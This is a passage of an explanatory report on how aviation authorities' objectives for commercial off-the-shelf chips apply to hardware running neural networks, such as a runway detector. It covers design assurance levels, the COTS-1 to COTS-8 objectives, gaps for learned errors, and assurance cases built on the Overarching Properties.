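# Certifying off-the-shelf components that run deep neural networks

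## Commercial parts, neural networks and how aircraft equipment is approved

Certifying a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) device means showing an aviation authority that a part built for other markets is fit for a stated use in an aircraft. Many customers buy such a part, and the aircraft company neither controlled nor can fully inspect its development. Common examples are processors, memories and graphics chips. The company that asks for the approval, called the applicant, normally supports its request with records of how its own engineers specified, designed and checked the equipment, but it has few such records for a COTS device. This gap in the evidence is larger when the device runs a deep neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from example data instead of written instructions, because the chips that run such networks are complex and the network's behaviour can be described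 only statistically.

According to *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), commercial aircraft still carried no AI components in November 2024, not even in their entertainment systems. The paper's review of 70 papers on proposed uses found a cluster of computer-vision applications that are both technically complex and critical to safety.

Runway detection for landing is one such application and a good running example. A camera photographs the ground ahead during the approach, a neural network marks where the runway lies in the image, and other equipment turns that position into guidance. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues sketched such a system in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2020), though they had built only a small part of it. They point out that far from the airport, the detector's priority is to avoid mistaking a highway for a runway.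 Close to the ground, the worst error is to miss an obstacle on the runway, and it hardly matters whether the network labels that obstacle a car or a fire truck.

### Why avionics makers buy parts they cannot inspect

Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) devices are attractive for their performance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges in its guidance, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), that they give the aerospace industry more processing power and more functions per chip than it had before. This performance matters more for neural networks, which need heavy computation in flight as well as during training. Forsberg and colleagues doubted that traditional avionics hardware could handle that computation, and expected real systems to use new commercial platforms with massive parallelism.

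In exchange, the applicant loses access to the design details. Chip makers test their products to standards suited to the consumer, automotive or telecom market, but as the FAA notes, they usually keep the design data to themselves, and nobody has shown that their development was as rigorous as the risk in an aircraft demands. Integration makes the chips even harder to inspect, because functions that once sat on separate chips, with connections an engineer could probe, now share one package where those connections are out of reach. Some design errors are found only after the chip has gone on sale.

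The *Final Report for System-Level Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2017) is a draft research report that three Thales engineers wrote for the FAA, and is not FAA policy. It describes the typical COTS component as a black box. The applicant works from a datasheet, controls the inputs and observes the outputs. The engineers write that a designer can surround a doubtful part with monitors and other protections, but that these have to match the errors they are meant to catch. Because the kinds of error deep inside a commercial chip are mostly unknown, they conclude that the protections can only be coarse.

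Missing design data would matter less if an authority approved equipment on its test results alone. For complex equipment it does not.

### From failure condition to assurance level

Approval starts with how equipment failures or errors could affect the aircraft. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the rule is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular of August 2024, describes an accepted way to comply. Engineers first list a system's failure conditions, which are states that failures or errors could cause and that affect the aircraft or the people in it. They then assign each condition to one of five classes according to the severity of its effect, and the class determines how rare the condition must be.

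The class also determines a design assurance level (DAL), which grades the rigour of development from A down to E, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains. The work each level requires is easiest to see for software, where Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, lists how many objectives the standard DO-178C sets for each level.

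| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
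| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less; no calculation required | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E | 0 |

The probabilities are averages over a whole fleet: the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur in the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the hours those aircraft will fly. The figure of one in a billion comes from a simple division, which the International Federation of Airworthiness sets out. If all systems together may cause no more than one accident in 10 million hours, and a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal one, then each condition may use up a hundredth of the allowance:

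10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The FAA requires that a catastrophic condition have a low probability and that no single failure can cause it. It treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If two identical processors share a hidden design flaw, their failures may therefore count as one, because one cause could make both fail together (a common-cause failure).

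The same runway detector can fall into very different classes depending on how it is used. Suppose an automatic landing system relies on it alone to steer in fog. Misidentifying a road as a runway could then destroy the aircraft, so the failure condition is catastrophic and the development has to meet level A. If the detector only draws an outline on a display while two pilots look at the real runway through the windscreen, the same error might distract them for a moment, and a lower level would probably be enough. An authority therefore approves a part only for a specific use.

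Development is graded, in addition to the numerical targets, because numbers suit failures, such as a component wearing out, much better than they suit mistakes. The FAA does not count an error in requirements, design or implementation as a failure, although it may cause failures. Engineers can find such errors in a simple system by exhaustive testing and direct inspection, but in a complex system they cannot determine all the states, or there are too many to test. The accepted solution is development assurance, a planned and systematic effort to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. Completing all 71 software objectives gives grounds for confidence that few serious mistakes remain, but it does not establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ or any other failure rate.

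Three industry standards describe this effort:

- ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, from aircraft functions down to the requirements for each item of equipment.
- DO-178C covers the development of airborne software.
- DO-254 covers the development of airborne electronic hardware.

SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), the current edition of ARP4754, does not cover software and electronics in detail, which are the subjects of the other two documents. Authorities in the United States and Europe recognise all three as acceptable means of compliance. Applicants may propose another means, but few do for equipment they develop themselves. COTS devices are harder to handle because DO-254 relies on requirements, design reviews and verification records that only the chip maker is likely to have, if they exist at all. The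 FAA has therefore added eight objectives for such devices, and they apply in full or in part to hardware at levels A, B and C.

### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a long arithmetic expression, organised in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds a list of offsets *b*, and passes every result through a simple function *f*, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

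*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

The output *h* is the input to the next layer, and a network with many layers is called deep. In the runway detector, the first layer receives the brightness and colour of every pixel. The last layer might produce the image coordinates of the runway's corners and a score for how likely the image is to contain a runway. Image networks are mostly convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

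Training is the search for good values of *W* and *b*. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) consider supervised learning the reasonable first candidate for approval. In supervised learning, people collect images and label each with the right answer. A training program repeatedly runs the network on these images, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights a little to shrink the difference. Developers keep some of the labelled images out of this loop. They use one part, the validation set, to choose between versions, and another, the test set, to judge the final one. Then they freeze the weights.

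Running the trained network on new input is called inference, and only inference takes place in the aircraft. The weights stay constant, and the chip performs the same multiplications and additions for every image. Many of these operations can run in parallel, so specialised hardware called an accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processing unit, does them much faster than a general-purpose processor.

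Forsberg and colleagues observe that a network that no longer learns is deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. Ordinary software methods are still not enough, because they don't let an engineer infer how the network will behave on inputs nobody has tried. In conventional avionics software, every line of code traces back to a requirement and every requirement forward to code, so a reviewer can reason about whole ranges of input at a time. Vidot and colleagues explain why a network can't be traced this way. No one can fully describe, in words or even in a model, how a runway may look in every light and weather, so a large collection of images takes the place of the missing requirement. The weights that training produces correspond to no particular requirement.

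The remaining option is to test inputs, but there are far too many to test them all. Forsberg and colleagues give the example of images of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel. There are 2 to the power of 6,291,456 such images, a number with about 1.9 million digits. Almost all of them are noise, but those that could show a runway are still too many to count, and no camera produces exactly the same image twice. Determinism is of limited help because changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a network fail completely.

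Engineers therefore describe the network as a pollster describes an electorate. Let *r* be its true error rate over all the images it could meet in use, which no one can compute, and *r̂* the error rate on the sample of images they have. The guarantees that learning theory offers, in the general form that Vidot and colleagues give, look like this:

Pr( |*r* − *r̂*| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

In words, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured rate lies within ε of the true one. The margin ε depends on the number of samples, the complexity of the network and the confidence required. The statement concerns an average over many images, so it doesn't establish whether the network is right about a particular image on a particular approach. It also holds only if the sample resembles what the aircraft will encounter, so a sample of ten thousand pictures of dry runways at noon reveals very little about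 how the network will perform in snow at dusk.

A frozen network is mathematically deterministic, but faults in the hardware running it can change its answer to the same image. Accelerators hold weights and intermediate results in large buffer memories. Forsberg and colleagues warn that these memories are in many cases vulnerable to soft errors, which are transient faults that corrupt stored values without damaging the chip.

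### Three ways to buy a network and its hardware

How much of all this an applicant can examine depends on what it bought. There are three cases, which this report gives informal names that don't come from any regulation. With a *bought processor*, the hardware and its vendor software are commercial, and the applicant trains the network. With a *bought network*, the applicant gets the trained network from outside, with or without the data used to develop it, and usually runs it on a commercial chip. A *sealed product* is a finished device containing a network that the applicant cannot inspect, such as a smart camera that outputs runway positions.

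| What there is to inspect | Bought processor | Bought network | Sealed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Datasheet, manual and list of known faults; design usually hidden | The same, if the chip is commercial | Usually only the specification of the whole product |
| Vendor libraries | Documentation and the delivered code, often without its source | The same, if the chip is commercial | Hidden |
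| Weights | Open: the applicant produced them | Readable if the seller delivers an open file | Hidden |
| Training data | Open: the applicant chose them | Sometimes supplied, often not | Hidden |

Vendor libraries are the routines that carry out a network's layers on a particular chip. The FAA uses the term "COTS device" only for a semiconductor product sealed in its package, so the term covers neither these libraries nor a file of weights. A library that runs in the aircraft is software. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's equivalent guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level and produce the corresponding development records. Those records may not exist for a library supplied as compiled code.

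A buyer with access to a network's weights can run it on any number of images and measure how often it errs, but cannot tell from the weights whether the seller trained it on snow-covered runways. The training data would show this. Without that data, the buyer also has trouble trusting its own tests. Forsberg and colleagues want the test images prepared independently of the training images, and a buyer who has never seen the training set cannot rule out that the two overlap, especially if both parties used public pictures.

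The sealed product also falls outside the FAA's narrow definition, which excludes circuit board assemblies. It fits DO-254's wider definition of a COTS component, which includes any subsystem that a supplier develops for several customers and whose configuration is controlled by the supplier's or an industry specification. In an FAA research report, Thales engineers thought it acceptable to treat whole boards and replaceable units as COTS at level C or below. At levels A and B, they saw further concerns about intended function and safety features, particularly where the unit contains complex electronics.

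## The eight objectives for commercial devices and where neural-network hardware strains them

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote the eight objectives for COTS devices together, and EASA published the joint draft in 2018. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) came into use first, and the FAA's circular followed in October 2022. The objectives have the same numbers, COTS-1 to COTS-8, and the same substance in both documents.

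Neither document is law, and an applicant may propose another way to comply with the airworthiness rules. In Europe, the alternative has to give an equivalent level of safety, and EASA has to approve it. An applicant that chooses the FAA's circular should follow it in all applicable respects, unless the FAA accepts a deviation. The objectives state the results required, and the applicant describes how it will reach them in the Plan for Hardware Aspects of Certification it submits to the authority.

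### What each objective requires

COTS-1 requires the applicant to classify each relevant device as simple or complex, and only complex devices have to meet the other seven objectives. A device is complex if it has several elements that can interact, a significant number of modes, and functions that the user can configure so that data flow differently or share different resources. It is also complex if it contains advanced data processing, advanced switching or multiple processing elements, and both authorities list graphics processing as an example. Functions count even if the applicant never intends to use them. A GPU is therefore complex however small the network it runs, and a neural processing unit almost certainly is too, because it has many arithmetic units working in parallel.

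EASA considers it impractical to verify every possible configuration of a complex device and difficult to identify every potential failure. The other objectives make up for this with knowledge of the device's origin, faults, settings and use.

| Objective | Levels | What ordinarily meets it | With an accelerator running a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| COTS-1: complexity | A, B, C | List of relevant devices, classified as simple or complex, with reasons for borderline cases | Easy to meet, because the device is plainly complex |
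| COTS-2: component management | A, B, C; maturity of the device at A and B only | A process for selecting, qualifying and tracking parts, with access to manuals, known faults and notices of changes | Products change quickly and vendors keep much of the documentation secret |
| COTS-3: use outside the manufacturer's specification | A, B, C, where such use occurs | Reliability analysis and a study of technical suitability, for instance beyond the rated temperatures | Large chips vary between specimens and adjust their own speed |
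| COTS-4: microcode | A, B, C, where the manufacturer has not qualified the microcode or the applicant modifies it | A separate plan to show that the microcode is fit for its use | Secret microcode may control how the chip schedules the network's computation |
| COTS-5: known faults (errata) | A, B, C | Review of the manufacturer's fault list, with a verified remedy for each relevant fault | Fault lists for high-end GPUs are rarely available |
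| COTS-6: failure modes and common modes | A, B, C | List of the ways the used functions can fail, passed to the system safety assessment | A corrupted result can look like an ordinary detection; identical chips share design flaws |
| COTS-7: intended function and interfaces | A, B, C; effect of unused functions at A and B only | Definition of how the device is used, and tests of it with its software and neighbouring hardware | Drivers and libraries hide much of the interface; many functions of the chip lie idle |
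| COTS-8: altered critical settings | A, B | A verified remedy, such as re-reading the settings at intervals and restoring them | The text leaves open whether the network's weights count as settings |

A reader has to work out which levels each objective applies to from its wording. Bell Helicopter asked for a summary table during the consultation, but EASA and the FAA declined, saying that the objectives supplement DO-254 and a separate table could confuse people. EASA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2020), a collection of 420 comments with the agency's answers, includes this exchange. It also shows that the levels changed between the draft and the final text. As the General Aviation Manufacturers Association quoted the draft, COTS-6 covered failure modes only at levels A and B, and common modes only at level A. The final text has neither limit, so an applicant with a level C runway detector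 has to list how the chip can fail, which the draft would not have required.

At levels A and B, component management under COTS-2 includes judging the device's maturity. The FAA calls a complex device mature when the risk of unintended functions or misbehaviour is low, and says this risk falls as the device becomes widely used and users learn of its documented faults. Even if millions of people own a graphics card, an aircraft company learns little from their experience unless the maker discloses the card's faults.

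COTS-4 covers microcode, the low-level instructions, usually stored in the chip, that translate its commands into circuit operations. The authorities accept microcode as part of the device if the manufacturer delivers it, controls its versions and qualifies it together with the chip. Qualification means showing that the component can meet its specification in all the required conditions. If the manufacturer hasn't qualified the microcode, or if the applicant changes it, the applicant needs a separate way to show compliance. If an accelerator loads its microcode from a driver at start-up, a new driver version may bring new microcode, and the applicant then has to find out whether the manufacturer qualified that version with that chip.

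COTS-7 starts from how the applicant uses the device, which the FAA describes as an exhaustive list of conditions and constraints, including settings, timing and addressing. The configuration covers resets, clocks, the state at power-on and how unneeded functions are switched off. At levels A and B, the applicant also has to show that the unused functions cannot compromise the ones in use. A GPU that runs only a runway detector may have idle video decoders and display outputs that the applicant would have to account for.

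The critical settings in COTS-8 are those that the applicant considers necessary for proper use of the hardware and that could stop the device from performing its intended function if accidentally changed. A register that sets the clock speed clearly qualifies. A weight is harder to classify, because a flipped bit may change the detector's output even though the chip still multiplies correctly. An applicant could reasonably treat the weights as critical settings or as software data. They need protection either way, but the choice determines which engineers must demonstrate that protection and under which standard.

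Radiation can flip such a bit, but neither document covers the hardware's susceptibility to these single-event effects. EASA usually addresses them in a separate paper for each project, called a certification review item. An applicant who satisfies COTS-8 with a good recovery mechanism may therefore still have to give EASA an analysis of how often radiation will trigger that mechanism.

### What happened when Daedalean considered GPUs

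Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops avionics based on neural networks, compared the GPUs it could buy with several of these objectives. Its account is an appendix to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report with EASA. EASA staff co-wrote the report, but the appendix presents Daedalean's views, including why it favours another type of chip. The report also states that it has no bearing on future approvals. The edition with the appendix appeared in January 2024, but according to a footnote the report was completed in May 2021, so the account may describe an older market.

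Daedalean's products needed between two and five trillion 8-bit operations per second for each camera, and the company expected that figure to grow. This would require a modern high-end device such as a GPU. Daedalean objects to such devices because of secrecy, short product lives and the physical behaviour of large chips.

Vendor secrecy affects four of the objectives. Vendors usually provide installation manuals under non-disclosure agreements, but they treat the equivalent of a user manual or datasheet as a trade secret. The customer gets a driver for a few operating systems instead of an explanation of how the chip works. Daedalean reverse-engineered one open-source driver and partly adapted it, but couldn't get the information it needed to finish, even after signing all the legal agreements. It found no sufficiently powerful device whose vendor would reveal enough about the hardware-software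 interface to meet COTS-7.

Known faults are equally hard to learn about. According to Cima and colleagues, vendors usually fix them in a new driver without announcing it, or leave them unfixed because the device has reached the end of its life. Daedalean knew of no system for notifying users. There is therefore little information for meeting COTS-5, and no access to the fault data that COTS-2 requires. The appendix gives the example of AMD's Polaris 11 chip, which comes with about 650 kilobytes of microcode. This code controls power management and the scheduling of work on the processing units, among other things, and its contents are secret. Daedalean also believed that vendors leave some functions undocumented to avoid patent disputes, but gave no evidence.

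Short product lives make the maturity part of COTS-2 difficult to meet. Manufacturers maintain a design for several years at best before replacing it, so few designs have time to mature. Support for the part, however, has to last as long as the aircraft. Daedalean saw no reason for this to change, because aviation buys too few chips to influence the vendors.

The physical objections fall under COTS-3. Outside the temperatures for which the manufacturer tested the chip, signals can change at the wrong moment and clock oscillators can run at an unexpected frequency or fail to start. Modern chips also vary their voltage and clock speed in response to temperature and current, over a range that the customer may not know. Large chips are more likely to have defects, so manufacturers may disable the defective regions and sell the rest, and data then have to travel around the disabled parts. Two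 chips with the same product name can therefore take different times to do the same computation. The runway detector could then deliver the position to the guidance equipment on time in the test aircraft but late in another aircraft of the same type.

Variation between specimens can also matter within the rated temperatures, where COTS-3 does not apply. The applicant would have to address it there under COTS-2 and COTS-7, by considering whether the parts it buys later still match the one it verified.

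Daedalean's preferred solution is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the buyer configures. Under EASA's text, this also changes which objectives apply. The applicant's own FPGA design is a custom device, so if it is complex it has to meet DO-254, with validated requirements, design reviews and timing analysis. The COTS objectives then cover only the purchased chip. The applicant has much more work to do, but on a design that its engineers can read.

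An applicant can also buy the accelerator's design as a file and place it on the FPGA. The authorities call such a file COTS intellectual property and have seven further objectives for it. For example, the applicant checks whether the provider verified the design through a trustworthy process that covers the intended use. If the provider's documentation or service record falls short, the applicant must compensate with its own assurance work, based on DO-254. The objectives for finished chips contain no equally general duty, so an applicant could face a more explicit requirement to make up for missing evidence when it buys the accelerator as a file than when it buys the same accelerator as a packaged chip.

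For developers who stay with a GPU, Cima and colleagues mention some partial solutions, mostly in connection with EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), which deals with processors whose cores share resources:

- Run only a small number of simple routines. The parallel threads then do the same work on different pieces of the image, and a developer can measure their timing systematically.
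- Choose the code in advance. Neural-network libraries often generate many versions of a routine and try them out when the program runs, to find the fastest. A developer can make this choice at design time, but is then tied to one hardware configuration and a few data layouts.
- Add hardware outside the GPU to control its access to the main memory, which it shares with the central processor.

Generated code is a problem even after the developer has fixed the choice, because a person is unlikely to be able to review it. The appendix leaves open what other method should establish the code's safety. Overall, it describes configuring a GPU to fit the multi-core guidance as "not infeasible" but hard. These measures make the device more predictable, but they don't produce a datasheet or a fault list.

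This is one company's experience, and the company had reasons to prefer a different chip. Other firms have sold GPUs to the avionics industry with more support. eeNews Europe's *Program ready embedded graphics processors with safety critical drivers* describes AMD processors that the supplier CoreAVI screens for temperature and stores for programmes lasting 15 to 20 years. In January 2015, Digital Engineering's *Airbus Defence and Space Adds AMD GPUs, OpenGL Drivers to Display Systems* reported that Airbus Defence and Space had chosen AMD graphics processors with certification packages for both chip and driver. Both articles repeat suppliers' claims, but they suggest that a specialised intermediary can ease the problems of COTS-2 and COTS-3. However, these drivers render graphics, and a neural network needs different libraries.

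### The earlier memorandum on graphics processors

European applicants once had guidance specifically for GPUs. EASA's *Development Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2011), usually known by its number, SWCEH-001, was a non-binding certification memorandum with a chapter on commercial graphics processors in cockpit displays. It listed eight hazards:

- hazardously misleading information on a display
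- failure of several displays from a common cause
- variations in the device during its production life
- configurable elements
- the need to keep monitoring the supplier's data
- unintended functions
- software drivers for OpenGL, a standard interface for drawing graphics
- the component's failure rate

*Assurance Strategy for New Computing Platforms in Safety-Critical Avionics* (Forsberg, Schwierz and Lundqvist, 2019) examines the assumptions behind that chapter. The chapter assumed that the GPU was a separate chip, that avionics makers used it only for graphics, and that its very short life made design errors more likely. Because so much about such a chip was uncertain, the memorandum set out low-level activities for every GPU. Forsberg and colleagues consider guidance this detailed unsuitable for new kinds of hardware.

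The assumption of a short life still held years later, when Daedalean made the same complaint. The assumption of a separate chip is outdated, because many GPUs now share a chip with other processors. The restriction to graphics matters most for a neural network. An engineer can check a GPU's drawing of an altitude scale because the drawing commands determine the correct picture, but nobody knows the correct output in advance when the GPU runs a runway detector on a new photograph.

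Most of the old hazards have a counterpart in the eight objectives. COTS-6 covers common causes of failure, COTS-2 and COTS-5 cover supplier data, and COTS-7 and COTS-8 cover unintended functions and configuration. Drivers and misleading information have no direct counterpart. Drivers are software, so they come under DO-178C. The system safety assessment, which receives the chip's failure modes through COTS-6, addresses misleading information.

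The memorandum is no longer in force. EASA reissued it in January 2018 as *Development Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware*. The December 2025 edition of EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* lists it as superseded by the decision that also created AMC 20-152A through *AMC-20 Amendment 19* (2020). No separate chapter on GPUs took its place, and the COTS section of AMC 20-152A mentions graphics processing only as an example of complexity.

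EASA was still publishing AMC 20-152A with its 2020 wording in July 2026. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-12 (C)* (2025), a newer proposal for the same series of documents, lists a change to the guidance on extended-range flights by twin-engined aeroplanes. The FAA's circular dates from 7 October 2022. The eight objectives in AMC 20-152A and the FAA's circular do not mention neural networks, weights or training data.

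### Missing evidence and missing objectives

An applicant can fail to show that a neural network's hardware is fit for use because the applicant lacks evidence for an objective or because no objective covers the problem, and these two gaps need different remedies.

Suppose the runway detector's network is excellent but runs on a GPU like those Daedalean describes. COTS-5 clearly applies and is sensible, because a fault in the chip could corrupt the runway position. The applicant can't meet it because the manufacturer won't provide the list of faults. A more cooperative manufacturer or a better-documented chip could solve the problem.

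A neural network can make errors even when the chip is fully documented and the applicant has satisfied all eight objectives. For example, if the training images included very few winter landscapes, the network might mark a frozen river as the runway on a snowy approach. The chip would have performed every multiplication correctly, with no relevant fault, failed function or changed setting. Because the error came from the training data, no COTS objective covers it, and even the chip maker's complete records would not help the applicant find it.

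Forsberg and colleagues recognised this second problem in the draft of the objectives. They write that the draft was supposed to address all existing kinds of COTS component but did not address new technologies such as hardware-accelerated machine learning. They propose an additional objective, ML-OBJ-1, which would require the applicant to quantify the probability of an undetected misleading error (a wrong output that looks valid and that the system does not detect) and show that this probability is appropriate to the function.

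They argue that an applicant can't meet this objective for the component in isolation, because engineers train it for a certain purpose. This is convincing, since the same GPU could run an accurate runway detector in one aircraft and a poor one in another, so its datasheet can't give a single misleading-error rate. The proposed objective identifies the quantity that matters, but it doesn't specify how to measure it or how small it has to be for a given use.

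Some problems arise when a trained network is converted to run on the chip. Developers often train a network with high-precision numbers and then convert the weights to 8-bit integers so that an accelerator can process them faster. The rounding changes the outputs slightly. If a detector needs a score of 0.90 to report a runway, an image that scored 0.901 before conversion may score 0.899 afterwards, and the runway would go unreported. Tests of the hardware alone would miss this problem because the chip runs the converted network correctly. Tests of the original network would also miss it because that network still reports the runway.

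Cima and colleagues therefore make it a fundamental requirement that a network's performance guarantees still hold when it moves from the development computer to the equipment in the aircraft. Their proposed development process includes one step for checking the deployed network's accuracy, execution time and memory use, and another for checking that developers used the right data throughout. These steps belong to what EASA calls learning assurance. In April 2021, the agency opened a consultation on a first set of learning assurance objectives for applications that assist a human. This work addresses errors learned from data, but it is separate from the COTS objectives.

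The size of each gap also depends on what the applicant bought. If the applicant bought a processor, all eight objectives apply to the chip, and the applicant at least has the training data to investigate learned errors. An applicant who bought a network could complete all eight objectives for the chip without knowing anything about how the seller trained the network.

The objectives are awkward to apply to a sealed product such as a smart camera. They cover the complex chips inside that contribute to its function, but not the camera as a whole. In another objective, CBA-1, EASA expects the applicant to have a development process for boards that carry such chips, covering requirements, validation, verification and configuration management. The camera maker has already developed the board, perhaps for shops and car parks, so the applicant would need evidence from that company, which may never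 have received it from the chip maker.

### Is technology-neutral wording enough?

One argument against adding new objectives is that the existing ones are technology-neutral. They state the required results and leave the method to the applicant, so they can apply to a chip that nobody had imagined in 2020. The fate of SWCEH-001, whose GPU chapter depended on assumptions about a particular use, supports this argument. EASA also reports that none of the 33 commenters on the draft disagreed with the proposal. Forsberg and colleagues want an additional objective for neural networks, but they could still fit all eight existing ones into their general scheme for approving components.

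This reply is mostly right about the chip. The definition of complexity includes accelerators, and the objectives cover their documentation, faults, microcode and settings. A special chapter on GPUs might soon be out of date again. But neutral wording cannot supply evidence that a vendor withholds, and it can make the lack of evidence harder to see. COTS-5 requires an assessment of the relevant errata, so if the manufacturer publishes none, an applicant could meet the literal wording without learning anything. COTS-2 at least partly prevents this reading, because it requires the component management process to address access to the errata. An authority would need to read the two objectives together.

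The objectives are harder to extend to learned errors, such as mistaking a river for a runway. COTS-7 requires the applicant to verify the use of the device "according to the intended function of the hardware", and the surrounding text suggests a narrow reading of that function. EASA expects the development of the circuit board to define it, and for an accelerator board it would normally be to compute the network's layers correctly and on time. The board can do this even when the network mistakes a river for a runway. COTS-7 could also be read to cover the mistake if the intended function is to find runways, in which case the hardware has failed to perform its function and the applicant has to investigate.

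An applicant could still write "find the runway" into the board's requirements, and for a smart camera this would be natural. COTS-7 would then cover learned errors in principle, but it would not help the applicant deal with them, because it contains no measure of acceptable error and no criterion for whether the test images represent the approaches the aircraft will fly. COTS-6 is even harder to apply to learned errors, because it concerns failure modes of the device's functions and appears under the heading of device malfunctions.

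The eight objectives were meant only for hardware, leaving the network to the software and systems standards. But DO-178C, the software standard, doesn't close the gap either, because no one can trace trained weights to requirements.

Forsberg and colleagues also object that all such guidance, whether it lists objectives or activities, assumes that following it gives sufficient assurance that the component works according to its specification. Long experience may justify this assumption for an ordinary microcontroller. For an accelerator with secret microcode and a short history, the applicant may have to rely on indirect evidence for several objectives, and an authority would want to know why that evidence is enough. Because both authorities accept other means of compliance, Forsberg and colleagues propose that the applicant present this reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument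 that connects each claim about the component to the evidence for it.

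## Arguing from properties instead of prescribed activities

Over two years, Forsberg, Schwierz and Lundqvist developed a framework that combines an assurance case with the three Overarching Properties, which an international working group had proposed as a sufficient basis for approving a product. *Assurance Case to Structure COTS Hardware Component Assurance for Safety-Critical Avionics* (Schwierz and Forsberg, 2018) reviewed what authorities and researchers had written about COTS hardware since the early 1990s and arranged the methods in an assurance case. *Emerging COTS-based computing platforms in avionics need a new assurance concept* (Forsberg and Schwierz, 2019) added a way to include objectives for a particular technology. A month later, Forsberg and colleagues tried the framework on one of the authorities' objectives and on two new ones for emerging hardware.

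### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case contains a claim, evidence, and an explicit argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim, as Rushby explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). A standard such as DO-178C mostly specifies the evidence. The committee that wrote it must have had reasons for thinking this evidence sufficient, but the standard does not include them. An applicant who wants to use a different method therefore has no explicit reasoning to compare it with.

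Suppose an applicant claims that the runway detector delivers each position within 50 milliseconds. The argument could rest on two smaller claims, that the network takes at most 40 milliseconds on its accelerator and that the rest of the board adds at most 10. If both are true, the conclusion must be true, so this step is deductive. The applicant supports the 40-millisecond limit with timing measurements. That step is inductive, because an unmeasured chip could exceed the limit even if every measured chip stayed within it. Once the applicant has written this down, a reviewer can see that the doubt lies in the measurements and ask how many chips the applicant measured.

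Engineers had already used such arguments for commercial software. Ye and Kelly (2004), in *Contract-Based Justification for COTS Component within Safety-Critical Applications*, studied a commercial database in a prototype that would advise military engineers whether an aircraft with faulty equipment could still fly. A wrong answer could lead to a crash, and they found that any one of the database's dangerous failures could cause a wrong answer by itself. They turned each failure into an objective, such as not failing to retrieve an entry, and set how strong the assurance for each objective must be. The buyer records next to each objective what the evidence about the database can support. Ye and Kelly call the completed table a contract. If the seller later replaces the database with a new version, the buyer can use the contract to see which claims to check again.

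For hardware, the closest predecessor is *A Structured Assurance Case for Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (Berthon, 2018). Berthon was one of the Thales engineers who wrote the FAA research report on COTS hardware. They concluded that applicants could not drop DO-254 entirely, and that the systems standard ARP4754 provides no evidence about COTS parts. They recommended a more system-wide approach, which Berthon developed into a structured assurance case. According to Forsberg and colleagues, he suggests basing the evidence on the design assurance level, which their own framework does not yet do.

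### The three Overarching Properties

The Overarching Properties came out of an FAA effort, begun in 2015, to streamline certification. The working group had support from NASA, the FAA and EASA, and looked for a few general statements that would capture the dozens of objectives in the existing standards. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, set out the result in a NASA memorandum. In substance, the properties are:

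- Intent: the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want.
- Correctness: the product is correct with respect to that record, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact.

*From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) reproduces the definitions behind these statements. The "desired behavior" is what the stakeholders want, including the constraints that come from regulations and from the safety assessment. The "defined intended behavior" is the written record of the desired behavior. Foreseeable operating conditions are all the known normal and abnormal conditions, inside and outside the system, in which people use it. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. The group avoided familiar words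 such as "requirements" and "validation" because it expected readers to rely on the meanings they already knew and ignore the definitions.

Intent would fail for the runway detector if the airline expected it to work on snow-covered runways and nobody wrote this down. Correctness would fail if the record mentioned snow but the detector missed snow-covered runways. Innocuity would fail if an idle video decoder on the same GPU could overwrite the detector's memory in flight.

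Before beginning the argument, an applicant needs a safety assessment, the assurance levels that follow from it, and records of the intended behaviour and operating conditions. The applicant must also keep all the evidence under change control and show that the product works correctly in the integrated system or a representative environment.

The group assumed that stakeholders know enough to express the behaviour they want, and an applicant must state this assumption but need not justify it. This seems generous for a neural network, since nobody can fully describe how a runway may look. An airline can still set a more general requirement, such as a detector that finds the runway in any weather in which the aircraft may land. Most of the difficulty then falls under Correctness, because the applicant must show that the network finds the runway in conditions its training images may not include.

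### From one claim to six

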